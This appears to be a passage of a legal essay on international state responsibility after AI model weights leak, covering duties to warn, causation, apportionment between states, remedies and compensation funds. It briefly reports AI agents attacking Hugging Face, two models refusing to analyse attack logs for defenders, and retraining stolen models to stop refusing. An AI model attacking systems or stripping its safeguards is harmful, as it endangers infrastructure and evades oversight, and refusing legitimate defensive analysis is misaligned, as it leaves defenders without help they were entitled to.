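Besides warning C, A should investigate and make the firm preserve evidence while it repairs the damage. Repair and preservation can conflict. Willison reports that after an outage on 4 July, OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, fixed the flaw and deleted the agents' messages. Deleting material that attackers can still use is sensible, but a firm that keeps no copy may destroy the best record of what happened.

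Outside investigators would make A's account more believable. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the incident and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, but limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July. If A set similar limits on an inquiry into a leak, C would ask what happened in the weeks before the period it covered.

Trying to remove copies is worthwhile when few people have them. After the open-server leak, A might identify all 60 downloaders from the firm's logs, and it could seek court orders against those within its jurisdiction. Once the files are on torrents, trying to remove them achieves very little, and a court should not blame A for giving up.

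The *Alabama* award supports a stricter view of copies that A can still reach. The arbitrators found Britain's efforts to catch the ship after it escaped too feeble to release Britain from responsibility it had already incurred. They also criticised Britain for letting the ship into its colonial ports several times when it could have detained it. By analogy, if A learns that the gang is running the stolen model in one of A's own data centres, A cannot claim that it is powerless to act.

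Defenders in C would need to know which weaknesses the model exploits well and how to recognise its attacks. They might also need a model of their own. James reports that two Anthropic models refused to analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face, which used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 instead. A could ask its developers to give verified hospital security teams access to models that will do this analysis. No existing rule clearly requires that much, but offering it would show good faith.

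### Silence, and when secrecy excuses it

Failure to warn may be C's strongest claim after any of the three leaks. C would have to prove that A knew of the leak, could have warned C in time, and did not. It would not have to prove that A should have required SL4 or that a reasonable parliament would have passed a better law. Albania lost the Corfu Channel case for much the same reason. Sending a warning also takes so little effort that A could hardly plead lack of capacity.

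The claim still has weak points. The mines were in Albania's own waters, whereas the weights may be on a server in another country when A learns that they are gone. C would reply that the Court also based the duty to warn on elementary considerations of humanity, which do not depend on where the danger is. This is a reasonable reading, but no court has applied it to a danger that had left the state's territory. Even a successful claim might cover only the part of the damage that the hospitals could have prevented if warned.

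A's most likely excuse is secrecy. Under the 2001 articles, a state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or protects industrial secrets, but it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the Law of Transboundary Aquifers* contain a similar clause for defence and security. According to the commentary on the 2001 articles, a state can still provide information such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. That is most of what C's hospitals would need. A could keep secret how the thieves got in, which of its spies found out and how the firm's remaining defences work.

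The commentary also describes the secrecy clause as a narrow exception to three other articles on sharing information, and the article on emergencies is not one of them. C could therefore argue that secrecy is no excuse in an emergency. A would answer that the clause contains no such limit. Under either reading, a state needs a much better reason to say nothing than to withhold some of the information.

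State A could have a good reason to delay warning state C for a day or two. Suppose A's police trace the only known copy of the weights to a rented server and plan to seize it within 36 hours. If the thief heard of a warning, he might distribute more copies, so waiting could protect C better than warning it immediately. That justification ends when the seizure fails or the police find signs of a second copy. It would also be weaker if A could have told C's cyber agency in confidence. Fear of embarrassing the firm, or of giving C evidence for a lawsuit, would not justify any delay.

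## Proving that the leak caused the harm, and dividing the loss

State C could prove that A owed it a duty and broke it, and still receive no compensation. In paragraph 433 of its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that a state is responsible for a wrongful act attributable to it "whether the act causes harm or not". But an injured state that asks for reparation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and particular damage.

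So if A never inspected its developers, a court could declare that A broke its duty without deciding whether an inspection would have helped. But C may still have to show that someone misused the weights, just as the Court held in *Bosnia Genocide* that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place.

### Srebrenica and Ituri

In *Bosnia Genocide*, the ICJ (2007) found that Serbia had the means to try to prevent the killings at Srebrenica and did not use them. Serbia was responsible for that failure whether or not an attempt would have worked. But it would owe compensation only if the Court could conclude, with enough certainty, that the genocide would "in fact have been averted" had Serbia done its duty (para. 462). Nobody had shown that, so Bosnia, which had asked for full compensation, received only a declaration that Serbia had broken the Convention.

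A would rely most on the precedent of *Bosnia Genocide*. Even if A's inspectors should have visited the firm, B's spies might have got in anyway, and on the reasoning in that case C would then get a declaration but no money. This reasoning is hard on claimants, because a government that does nothing produces no evidence of what an effort would have achieved.

C would prefer the ICJ's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), which set the $325 million Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its military operations there between 1998 and 2003. Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri and failed to restrain other armed groups there. The Court reversed the burden of proof for Ituri, so Uganda had to pay for harm there, including harm by rebels acting on their own account, unless it could show that its failure had not caused a particular injury. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed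 Activities Reparations Judgment* points out that the Court based this reversal on the nature of Uganda's duty as an occupier.

Uganda cited *Bosnia Genocide* in its defence. The Court said that its 2007 judgment in that case was limited in scope and that an occupation was not comparable. But outside Ituri, the district Uganda had occupied, the Congo had to prove causation in the usual way, and it received nothing for the acts of rebel groups that Uganda neither controlled nor had a duty to restrain.

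C's claim looks more like the claims from outside Ituri, so C would probably have to prove causation. C could argue that A governs the place where the firm kept the weights, much as Uganda governed Ituri, but in *Corfu Channel* the Court refused to shift the burden of proof merely because a state controls its own territory. C can still point out that the Court has said the necessary causal link may vary with the rule that the state broke, and has accepted that courts can apply the burden of proof flexibly when the defendant is better placed to establish the facts.

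The climate opinion helps both sides a little. The ICJ said that its usual test for causation was flexible enough for climate damage. It rejected some states' argument that nobody could ever prove causation for such damage, and other states' argument that a court should presume it.

### Whether better care would have stopped the leak

The insider leak is the easiest of the three hypothetical cases to prove. If the regulator had enforced the rule limiting access to staff who needed it, the engineer could not have copied the weights, and C could prove this from the firm's access list. The open-server case is nearly as easy, because a cheap precaution would have prevented the mistake.

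Causation is much harder to prove for the theft by B's intelligence service, because B's agents might have found another gap if the firm had closed the one they used. C would have to show that B would have failed altogether, or that the copying would have taken so long that the firm would have noticed and stopped it. C's claim for money against A is therefore weaker when the thief is more skilled, even if A's supervision was very poor.

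If C instead complains that A did not warn it, C has to prove what its hospitals would have done between Monday and Friday if warned. C has that evidence in its emergency plans and in records of how staff handled earlier alerts. A would want to see the same records. If the hospitals had ignored three urgent security notices that year, A could fairly argue that they would have ignored this one too.

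### Whether the attacker used the leaked model

If a gang runs a stolen model on its own machines, the firm that built the model has no logs of that use. The hospitals would see stolen passwords, exploited flaws and commands arriving faster than a person can type, but an attacker could have used any of many models to do this. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, even though it had their transcripts.

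The best evidence would be a server that the police seized with the weights still on it. An expert could compare those weights with the firm's originals. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests usually changes its weights only slightly, so they should still be recognisable. A watermark like Mistral's might also show which copy had leaked.

Without a server, C would need gang members' messages, testimony from a criminal trial, or evidence that the attack was so advanced that only two or three existing models could have carried it out. The inferences that *Corfu Channel* allows would help C less here, because the gang has most of the evidence and A may know as little as C.

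### Crimes committed by someone else

A's lawyers would say that the gang shut down the hospitals, and that no regulator in A wanted it to. In many domestic legal systems, a stranger's deliberate crime can free someone who was careless earlier from liability, but international tribunals have not adopted that as a general rule. Albania had to compensate the United Kingdom in full even though someone else laid the mines, and Britain paid for ships that the crews of Confederate cruisers had sunk.

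The International Law Commission likewise found that international practice does not support reducing reparation when another cause contributed to the injury, unless the victim was at fault. It said so in its commentary on Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which requires full reparation for the injury a wrongful act causes. The Commission thought this even clearer when the other cause was a private person, because there may be no other state to pay.

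It makes sense that misuse by thieves does not excuse a state that failed to guard model weights. The duty to guard them exists because thieves might misuse them, and if that misuse excused the state, a breach would never lead to compensation.

Some harm is still too remote for compensation. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (Oyarzábal, 2026) lists the tests that tribunals have used, including directness, foreseeability and proximity. The Commission's commentary adds another test, whether the harm was of the kind that the broken rule was meant to prevent. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission concluded in 2007 that the choice between such tests often does not change the result.

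The *Alabama* arbitrators gave an example of the limit when they excluded the United States' additional claims for higher insurance premiums, for merchant ships that moved to foreign flags, and for the cost of a longer war. By analogy, C could claim for repairing the hospitals' computers and moving patients elsewhere, but probably not for a fall in tourism after the news got out.

Causation also depends on how the gang got the weights. If it downloaded them from the open server, only its own crime came between A's failure and the damage. If it got them from B, A would have a weak argument that it had no reason to expect a foreign intelligence service to lose its copy, since the Shadow Brokers have already published the NSA's tools. The argument would be stronger if B had guarded the copy for two years before a corrupt official sold it, because A's failure would then be much further from the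 harm and the model would be out of date.

### Whether an equal open-weight model would have appeared anyway

Even if the gang used the leaked model, A could argue that the gang would soon have had an equally good free one. The law allows this argument because, under the classic rule quoted by the ICJ in *Bosnia Genocide*, reparation should restore the situation that would "in all probability" have existed without the wrongful act. In that situation, the gang would still have had access to any model that was free for anyone to download.

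*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives the latest general estimate of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

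For an attack on hospitals, hacking ability matters more than a general score, and the estimates for it differ:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.
- The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
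- The American testing centre compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with a closed model from December 2025 on overall ability but with one from February 2026 on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore implies a gap of about six months in general and only about four on hacking.

A tribunal could therefore hear credible evidence for any figure from about two to seven months. An average can also hide a large difference on the tasks that matter most. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American tests in which Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, could not complete the hardest levels of a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). If the gang needed that ability to get into the hospitals, C could argue that no free model would have been good enough.

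These estimates count from the day the public could first use the closed model, so they need adjusting for the stolen model's age at the time of the theft. With a lag of six months, a thief gains a two-month advantage by taking a model four months after its release, and an eight-month advantage by taking it two months before. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and those are among the most likely targets for theft.

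C has two further replies. First, if the free model's developer used the leaked weights to build it, A cannot use that model to show what would have happened without the leak. Second, even delaying the attack would have had value. If the gang shut down the hospitals in the first week, a free model that arrived five months later could not have caused that shutdown, and the hospitals might have fixed their weaknesses in the meantime. A would answer that the gang would have attacked later. No international court appears to have decided how to treat harm that a different tool would have caused later.

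### A claim for $250 million

Suppose the gang attacks C's hospitals repeatedly, costing them $250 million in the five months before an equally capable open-weight model appears. C does not claim for later losses. Weaker tools would have caused 40 per cent of the damage anyway, and the hospitals' own neglect justifies a further cut of 20 per cent. Experts put the chance that proper care would have prevented the leak at 70 per cent.

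| Step | Calculation | Amount left | Support in existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count losses only until an equal open-weight model appears | Five months of losses | $250 million | Reasonable in principle, but untested |
| Remove what weaker tools would have caused | Minus 40% ($100 million) | $150 million | Good |
| Reduce for the victim's neglect | Minus 20% ($30 million) | $120 million | Good, under Article 39 |
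| Apply the chance that proper care would have worked | Times 70% | $84 million | Very little |

The choice of cut-off has a large effect. If losses were a steady $50 million a month, a three-month lag would reduce the starting figure to $150 million and the figure after the first three steps to $72 million. A seven-month lag would give $350 million and $168 million. C's experts would therefore cite the tests of hacking ability that show a long lag, and A's would cite Raschka.

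The $100 million is removed because reparation restores the situation that would have existed without the breach, and that money would have been lost even if A had done everything right. Reducing the award because the gang was also to blame would be a different step, since it would cut into the $150 million that the gang's crime and A's failure caused together.

The 40 per cent would be difficult to prove. Free models can do damage. In tests listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. But a court could not infer from these tests how many of C's hospitals a gang with GLM 5.3 could have shut down. C's experts might have to rerun parts of the attack with weaker models on copies of the hospitals' systems.

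A court would want some such basis for the figure. In *Armed Activities*, the Congo asked Uganda to pay for 45 per cent of certain damage because that was supposedly the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The ICJ said this figure had no basis in law or in fact. But when a wrongful act clearly caused an injury and only the extent is uncertain, the Court may exceptionally award a single overall amount within the range the evidence suggests.

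### The hospitals' own neglect

Article 39 requires a court to take account of any wilful or negligent contribution to the injury by the injured state, or by any person or body for whom it claims. A private hospital's carelessness therefore counts against C. The Commission's commentary describes such negligence as a lack of due care for one's own property or rights. The negligence need not be gross, and its effect depends on how much it contributed to the damage.

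A hospital that left a well-known flaw open for six months after the software's maker released a fix would be an obvious case for a reduction. If the stolen model found a flaw that nobody knew about, the hospital's slow updates made no difference and A should get no reduction. The same goes for attacks like those on Firefox, because a hospital cannot install a fix that has not yet reached it.

The 20 per cent would be a matter of judgement. In disputes between foreign investors and governments, the tribunal in *MTD v. Chile* (2004) halved the damages because the investors had failed to protect themselves, and the tribunal in *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2012) cut damages by a quarter. Oyarzábal warns against relying too much on investment awards, since they vary significantly on causation and amounts.

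An injured state must also take reasonable steps to limit its losses once the harm has begun. If the hospitals could have restored their systems from backups in three days but took three weeks, C would probably recover nothing for the avoidable part. A court should not then reduce compensation again under Article 39 for the same delay. The 40 per cent carries a similar risk of double counting. If weaker tools would have succeeded only because the hospitals had not installed old fixes, excluding that damage already accounts for some of their neglect.

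### The 70 per cent chance

In *Bosnia Genocide*, the Court treated causation as all or nothing. On that approach, C should not receive $84 million, which is 70 per cent of $120 million. It should receive the full $120 million if a 70 per cent chance is certain enough, and nothing otherwise. Either result is possible, because the Court has never translated a "sufficient degree of certainty" into a percentage.

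C could cite *Armed Activities*, where the ICJ noted with approval that mass claims bodies had accepted weaker proof and reduced their awards to reflect the uncertainty. But those reductions concerned the amount of damage, and the Court did not suggest that a claimant who had probably, but not certainly, been harmed by a breach could recover a share of its loss proportional to that probability.

Some tribunals have compensated a lost chance of making money. In *Sapphire v. National Iranian Oil Company* (1963), an arbitrator awarded damages to a company that had lost the opportunity to look for oil, although nobody knew whether it would have found any. That was a contract dispute, and a court would have to extend that reasoning to compensate C for a lost chance of avoiding harm.

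There is a good argument for doing so. Over many cases like this one, a government that paid $84 million each time would pay, on average, for the harm its failures caused. If it paid $120 million each time, it would pay for more harm than that, and if it never paid, it would have little financial reason to improve its supervision. But the same logic would let C claim $6 million for a 5 per cent chance, and states would face claims over almost every leak. For now C should ask for $120 million, and suggest $84 million as a fallback or in settlement talks.

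### Dividing the loss between A and B

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible but may not recover more than its total loss. The article would apply if A and an ally jointly ran a government laboratory and lost a copy of the weights from it.

In the hospital example, A failed to supervise the firm, and B let its copy reach the gang. When states do different things like this, a court judges each by its own conduct and its own obligations, according to the Commission's commentary. The commentary gives the example of the Corfu Channel case, in which Yugoslavia apparently laid the mines and Albania failed to warn the ships. Nobody suggested that Albania should pay less because another state was also responsible.

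More recently, the ICJ said in *Armed Activities* that when several actors cause an injury, one of them may sometimes have to pay for all of it, and that in other situations the court should divide responsibility among them. It did not give a general test for choosing. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 31, a state pays for the whole injury except any part that is separable. If A's only breach was its failure to warn C from Monday onwards, for instance, any damage the gang did on Sunday is separable, and A does not pay for it.

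The Commission cites the *Zafiro* claim (1925), in which the crew of an American naval supply ship and unknown others looted British property in the Philippines. The tribunal could not tell who had taken what, so it made the United States pay for all the losses. It awarded no interest because the crew had clearly not done all of the damage.

By that standard A should owe the whole $120 million, since no particular hospital's losses can be assigned to A rather than to B. Suppose the court instead held A responsible for a quarter ($30 million) and B for three quarters ($90 million), because A was careless while B stole the weights. If C could not bring B before a court, it would probably never recover the $90 million. Full liability puts that risk on A, which, unlike C's hospitals, at least had the power to regulate the firm.

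Dividing the loss would also be difficult for the ICJ if B had not accepted its jurisdiction, because setting B's share would mean judging B's conduct. The Court could still hold A responsible for its own failures without deciding whether B did wrong, much as it held Albania responsible in the Corfu Channel case without deciding who had laid the mines.

If A paid everything, it would want B to reimburse part of it. Article 47 preserves any right a state already has to recover a contribution from the other responsible states, but it does not create one. B might also reply that it owed C no duty over the weights. If that were true, B would not be a responsible state, and A would have to pay alone.

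## Choosing remedies when the weights cannot be recovered

If a court holds A responsible, it can require A to end any continuing breach, undo what it can, pay for the damage and acknowledge the wrong. Since nobody can retrieve every copy, C would mainly want money. The International Law Commission observed in a draft commentary published by the United Nations that when one form of reparation is unavailable, the others, especially compensation, become correspondingly more important. But international courts have rarely awarded states large sums.

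### Stopping what is still going on

Article 30 requires a responsible state to stop a wrongful act that is continuing. In a 2000 UN report, James Crawford, then the Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility, treated this duty as separate from reparation. C can therefore invoke it without proving any loss.

The theft ends when the thief has the file, so no order can stop it. The copies in circulation are a lasting effect of a finished act, which the Articles distinguish from a continuing act. But some of A's own failures may be continuing. If the server is still badly guarded, A must make the firm fix it. If A has not warned C, it must do so now. If A knows that the gang is renting computers in its territory, it must act to shut them down.

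The duty must also still be in force. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, New Zealand asked the tribunal to order France to send its agents back to the Pacific island. The tribunal refused because the period for which France had promised to keep them there had expired. Similarly, if an equally capable open-weight model has appeared and A no longer has to protect the old weights, C cannot demand better security for them.

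### Deleting the copies within reach

Under Article 35, a responsible state must restore the earlier situation unless that is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. States usually do this by returning something, but when a file has been copied, the useful remedy is an order to delete the copies.

Article 35 excuses a state only "to the extent that" restitution is impossible, so A would still have to pursue the copies it can reach. After the open-server leak, for example, a court could require A to seek deletion from any of the 60 downloaders who live in A.

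The closest precedent is a dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized documents and data from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice to order Australia to return the material, destroy every copy it held and secure the destruction of any copies it had passed on. In March 2014 the Court ordered Australia to keep the material and any copies under seal until it decided the case. Australia returned the documents in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the Court never ruled on destruction.

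Sealing would also make sense for a stolen model, at least at first. C may need the gang's copy to prove that the gang used A's weights, so a neutral expert should keep one sealed copy while the holder deletes the rest. Nobody could be sure that B's intelligence service had deleted everything, since a hidden drive would be almost impossible to find. A university or a customer that wants to keep doing business with the firm is more likely to comply with a deletion order.

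C might also ask A to make the firm delete its original weights, so that no one can steal them again. That request would probably fail. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina asked the Court to order the Botnia mill dismantled, and the Court held that this was not an appropriate remedy for Uruguay's procedural breaches. Deleting the original weights would also do nothing about the copies already taken.

Restitution is more important in theory than in practice. In a Commission debate recorded by the United Nations, a speaker called it the primary form of reparation but accepted that states use compensation most often.

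### What compensation can cover

Article 36 covers any "financially assessable damage" that restitution has not made good, including lost profits if the claimant proves them. It does not allow punitive damages. Mārtiņš Paparinskis, who now leads the Commission's work on the subject, set out the gaps in the law in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2024). He points out that the International Court of Justice ordered compensation only once in the twentieth century, in Corfu Channel, and that the award gives almost no guidance on method.

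In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court awarded the United Kingdom £843,947 in a separate judgment eight months after its ruling on responsibility. This consisted of £700,087 for the loss of the *Saumarez*, £93,812 for damage to the *Volage*, and £50,048 for pensions, medical treatment and other costs relating to the dead and injured. Albania did not appear at the hearing, so the Court asked two Dutch naval experts to check the figures for the ships. They valued the loss of the *Saumarez* at £716,780, but the Court could not award more than the United Kingdom had claimed, and the amount C claims could limit its compensation in the same way.

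C could claim for its hospitals under similar headings, such as ruined equipment, emergency care and payments to bereaved families. The Court valued the *Saumarez* at its replacement cost at the time of its loss, and the same measure would suit a ventilator. It would not suit a claim by A against B for the theft of the weights, because the firm still has its model and the replacement cost would be close to zero. A would have to prove how much business the firm lost by no longer having exclusive use of the model.

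Defensive spending is harder to classify. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2018), Nicaragua had dug channels through a wetland in Costa Rican territory and cut down nearly 300 trees. The International Court of Justice awarded Costa Rica $378,890.59. Of this, $236,032.16 was for expenses, including some surveillance flights, satellite images and a dyke to block one of the channels. About $123,000 was for environmental damage and restoration, and about $20,000 was interest. The Court held that a state generally cannot recover the ordinary salaries of its officials, because it would have paid them anyway.

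Suppose C spends $30 million protecting its hospitals after learning of the leak. Under the Court's approach, it has a good claim for the $12 million paid to outside specialists but not for the $8 million in normal wages for its own staff. The remaining $10 million goes to a better network that C will use for years. A court should deduct the value of that lasting benefit, much as the Dutch experts did for scrap and equipment that the Royal Navy could still use.

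*Trail Smelter* allowed narrower recovery. The United States claimed the cost of investigating the fumes, but the award, published in UNRIAA, did not count such costs as damage. In 1941 the arbitrators allowed up to $7,500 a year for future American monitoring, but only for years in which the smelter caused damage. C should rely on the 2018 judgment because it is more recent and comes from the court most likely to be cited in a later case.

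If nobody has attacked C yet, it could reasonably claim for emergency measures against a specific threat, but it would probably get nothing for the increased risk itself. C might argue that the leak has made its hospitals less safe and use the rise in their insurance premiums to put a price on the danger, but the *Alabama* arbitrators excluded higher premiums. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait, was more flexible about precautionary spending. In 2001 it awarded about $243 million for monitoring and assessing environmental damage, without requiring proof in advance that every suspected harm had occurred. However, the Security Council had already declared Iraq liable for environmental damage.

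Compensation for wider economic losses is also doubtful. In its 1931 report, the joint commission on the Trail smelter allowed nothing for lost taxes or traders' lost business. In *Armed Activities*, the International Court of Justice left open whether a state can ever be compensated for damage to its whole economy, and rejected the Congo's claim for such damage on the evidence. C could more easily recover the cost of moving patients than the effect of the shutdowns on national income.

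### Past awards beside a large cyberattack

| Case | What the claimant asked for | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* (1949) | £843,947 | £843,947 |
| *Trail Smelter* (1938 and 1941) | About $2.1 million for damage and interest from 1932 | $78,000 and a lasting operating regime |
| *Pulp Mills* (2010) | Dismantling of the mill, compensation and guarantees | A declaration |
| *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2018) | About $6.7 million | $378,890.59 |
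| *Armed Activities* (2022) | More than $11 billion | $325 million |

Canada had separately agreed in the 1935 convention to pay $350,000 for the damage from the Trail smelter before 1932. The *Armed Activities* award consisted of $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. The Court let Uganda pay it in five yearly instalments of $65 million.

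C's claim for $120 million would be large by these standards but not unprecedented, whereas a claim for the damage from a worldwide attack would have no precedent. The White House adviser's figure of $10 billion for NotPetya is about 30 times the *Armed Activities* award. A stolen model that helped someone cause a pandemic could do far more damage.

The International Court of Justice awarded the Congo less than 3 per cent of what it claimed from Uganda, and Costa Rica less than 6 per cent of what it claimed from Nicaragua, partly because the evidence was poor. International law has no fixed ceiling on compensation, and the UN Compensation Commission eventually paid about $52 billion for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But the Commission had the Security Council's authority and a share of Iraq's oil revenue to pay from. Nothing similar would be available after a leak unless states created it.

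### The Commission's work on compensation

The International Law Commission's work on compensation is at too early a stage to give C a new rule. According to its online guide, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2026), the Commission took up the topic in 2025 and appointed Paparinskis as special rapporteur. His first report, A/CN.4/793 of March 2026, reviews Article 36, court decisions and state practice, and identifies questions for later work. The Commission reports that members debated it from 7 to 14 July and on 29 July adopted a chapter on the topic for their annual report.

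In his 2024 proposal, Paparinskis assumed that the rules on compensation do not vary with the obligation that the state broke, unless a special rule applies. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to tailor them to the obligation, because human rights courts, investment tribunals and courts dealing with environmental damage value losses differently. If Oyarzábal prevails, C would have to decide which field a leak of weights belongs to before it could say how a court should value the damage.

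Oyarzábal also supports a proposal by Paparinskis for a safeguard against crippling compensation. The Commission's 1996 draft on state responsibility included such a safeguard, barring reparation that would deprive a population of its own means of subsistence, but the 2001 Articles left it out. In *Armed Activities*, the Court did not decide whether a state's poverty should reduce an award, because it considered that Uganda could afford the $325 million awarded.

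A safeguard would make little difference to a claim against the United States. It might be decisive if a developer had kept its weights in a country with an annual economic output of $2 billion and the leak caused $5 billion of damage. Full payment could ruin that country's people, who had no say in where the firm put its servers, though the victims in C had no say either. A fair safeguard should at least take into account whether the host state can recover money from the developer, which may be much richer than the state.

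Oyarzábal is also concerned that large awards could discourage governments from regulating in the public interest, and asks whether a state's legitimate public purpose should affect compensation. That concern is much weaker here because C complains that A regulated too little, so the prospect of a large award would encourage A to regulate.

Delay can also make an award much larger. Oyarzábal cites *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), in which the award for a property worth $4.15 million grew to about $16 million after 22 years of interest. If C waited ten years for its $120 million, interest at 5 per cent would bring the total to $180 million if simple and about $195 million if compounded. In its 2001 commentary, the Commission was sceptical of compound interest, and Oyarzábal questions whether it belongs in this field.

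### Apologies, declarations and promises

Satisfaction under Article 37 addresses injury that is hard to measure in money. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, and it must not humiliate the responsible state. After French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour in 1985, the UN Secretary-General ruled that France should formally apologise to New Zealand and pay it $7 million.

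A court's declaration that a state breached its obligations can also be satisfaction, as it was in *Pulp Mills*. A declaration would not give C money for ventilators, but it would still be useful if C could not prove that A's breach caused the harm. Other governments could cite it when arguing for stricter rules, and A would find it hard to deny in a later dispute that it knew what was expected.

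C may care more about preventing another leak, and Article 30 provides for assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require". In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2616th meeting* (2000), one member accepted that repealing an unlawful law would be a guarantee of non-repetition but doubted that guarantees needed to be an independent concept.

The International Court of Justice rarely grants guarantees of non-repetition. In *LaGrand* (2001), Germany complained that the United States had not told arrested Germans of their right to consular help. The Court held that an American training and information programme met Germany's request for a general assurance. In *Pulp Mills* it refused Argentina's request for guarantees, because courts presume that a state will act in good faith after a ruling against it. A state injured by a leak would have a better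 chance after a second leak from the same firm, or if the responsible state openly refused to change its rules.

A guarantee about weights could be a binding security law, regular inspections or a halt to storing certain models until the firm meets a set standard. A court would probably state the result it wanted and leave A to choose the means. A temporary halt seems reasonable when inspectors know that the server is insecure. A permanent ban on storing frontier weights would go much further than C needs and would in effect close the business.

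*Trail Smelter* shows how detailed an order can be. The arbitrators limited the smelter's hourly sulphur emissions according to the season, the time of day and the wind, and required instruments to measure conditions. If the governments later disagreed about changing the regime, each would appoint a scientist to settle it, and the two scientists would choose a third if they could not agree. A similar order for weights could tighten the security rules when tests revealed a dangerous new ability, and relax them when an equally capable model became free to download. But in their 1935 convention, the governments had expressly asked the arbitrators what regime the smelter should follow, so C would probably need A's agreement before any tribunal wrote rules in that much detail.

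### Paying without proof of fault

None of these remedies helps C if B's spies got past sound defences and A broke no duty. States have sometimes agreed in advance that someone must pay compensation even in such cases.

The 1972 Space Liability Convention has the simplest rule. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if a private company launched it, and there is no cap on compensation. The same rule for weights would make A pay for its developer's leak without arguments about inspections or security levels.

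In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent almost C$14 million finding and removing it, and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without accepting liability. Nobody had been injured, so the payment was essentially for defensive spending. Even with a treaty requiring no proof of fault, Canada recovered less than a quarter of its costs. The Soviet Union also acknowledged that the satellite was its own, an advantage for Canada that C would lack.

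Nuclear treaties put the burden on the plant operator. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention, the operator is liable without proof of fault, must carry insurance and can limit its liability to a fixed amount. If the insurance falls short, the state where the plant stands must make up the difference, up to the same limit. A 1997 amendment raised the minimum limit to 300 million special drawing rights (roughly $400 million). People harmed by stolen nuclear material can also claim against the operator, but not more than 20 years after the theft. That period would be much too long for weights, because a model stolen 20 years earlier would be worthless.

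The Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss recommend a similar arrangement for hazardous activities in general. States should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to have insurance or other financial security, and consider industry-wide funds. If these sources fall short, the state should ensure that more money is available. Like the 2001 articles on prevention, the principles apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so they would not cover leaked weights.

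*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) draws on American tort law to argue for strict liability. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote after the Hugging Face hack that advanced AI, like blasting with dynamite, poses risks that no precaution can fully remove, in this case to digital infrastructure. He would let courts hold both the company hosting a model and the model's user liable for harm from testing or using it. He accepts that American courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage.

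His proposal would need to go further to cover a leak, because the gang itself would be hosting the stolen model. A 1978 decision by Alaska's supreme court offers some support for that step. It held companies that stored explosives strictly liable for a huge blast, even though thieves had set it off to hide their theft. But a stolen model does its damage away from where the developer kept it, while those explosives blew up where the companies had stored them.

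### Who would pay into a fund

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares ways of compensating people for AI harm that crosses borders, but does not propose a finished design. One model the paper considers is American nuclear insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private cover, capped at $50 million to $65 million by Tran's account, with a government guarantee above that. An international version for AI could start with private insurers, add national funds and use cooperation between states as the last layer. Tran also discusses the no-fault schemes for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, which paid people in countries with weak courts without requiring proof that a manufacturer had been careless.

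Tran's main worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. Vaccines protect the public, whereas AI companies build models mostly for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses, developers would keep the savings from storing weights cheaply and have less reason to store them securely. A fund should therefore get its money mainly from developers and charge more to those with worse security.

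Oil shipping already has a similar arrangement, in which companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea pay into an international fund for victims of tanker spills. Compensation is capped, and losses from a large spill can exceed the cap. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available for losses of more than €1 billion.

If ten developers each paid $50 million a year into a fund for leaks of covered weights (those a treaty requires them to protect), it would hold $2.5 billion after five years. That would cover C's $120 million claim 20 times over, but only a quarter of the damage from another attack on the scale of NotPetya. C would still have to show that the gang had used leaked weights, unless the fund accepted weaker evidence than a court would.

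### The temptation to hide a leak

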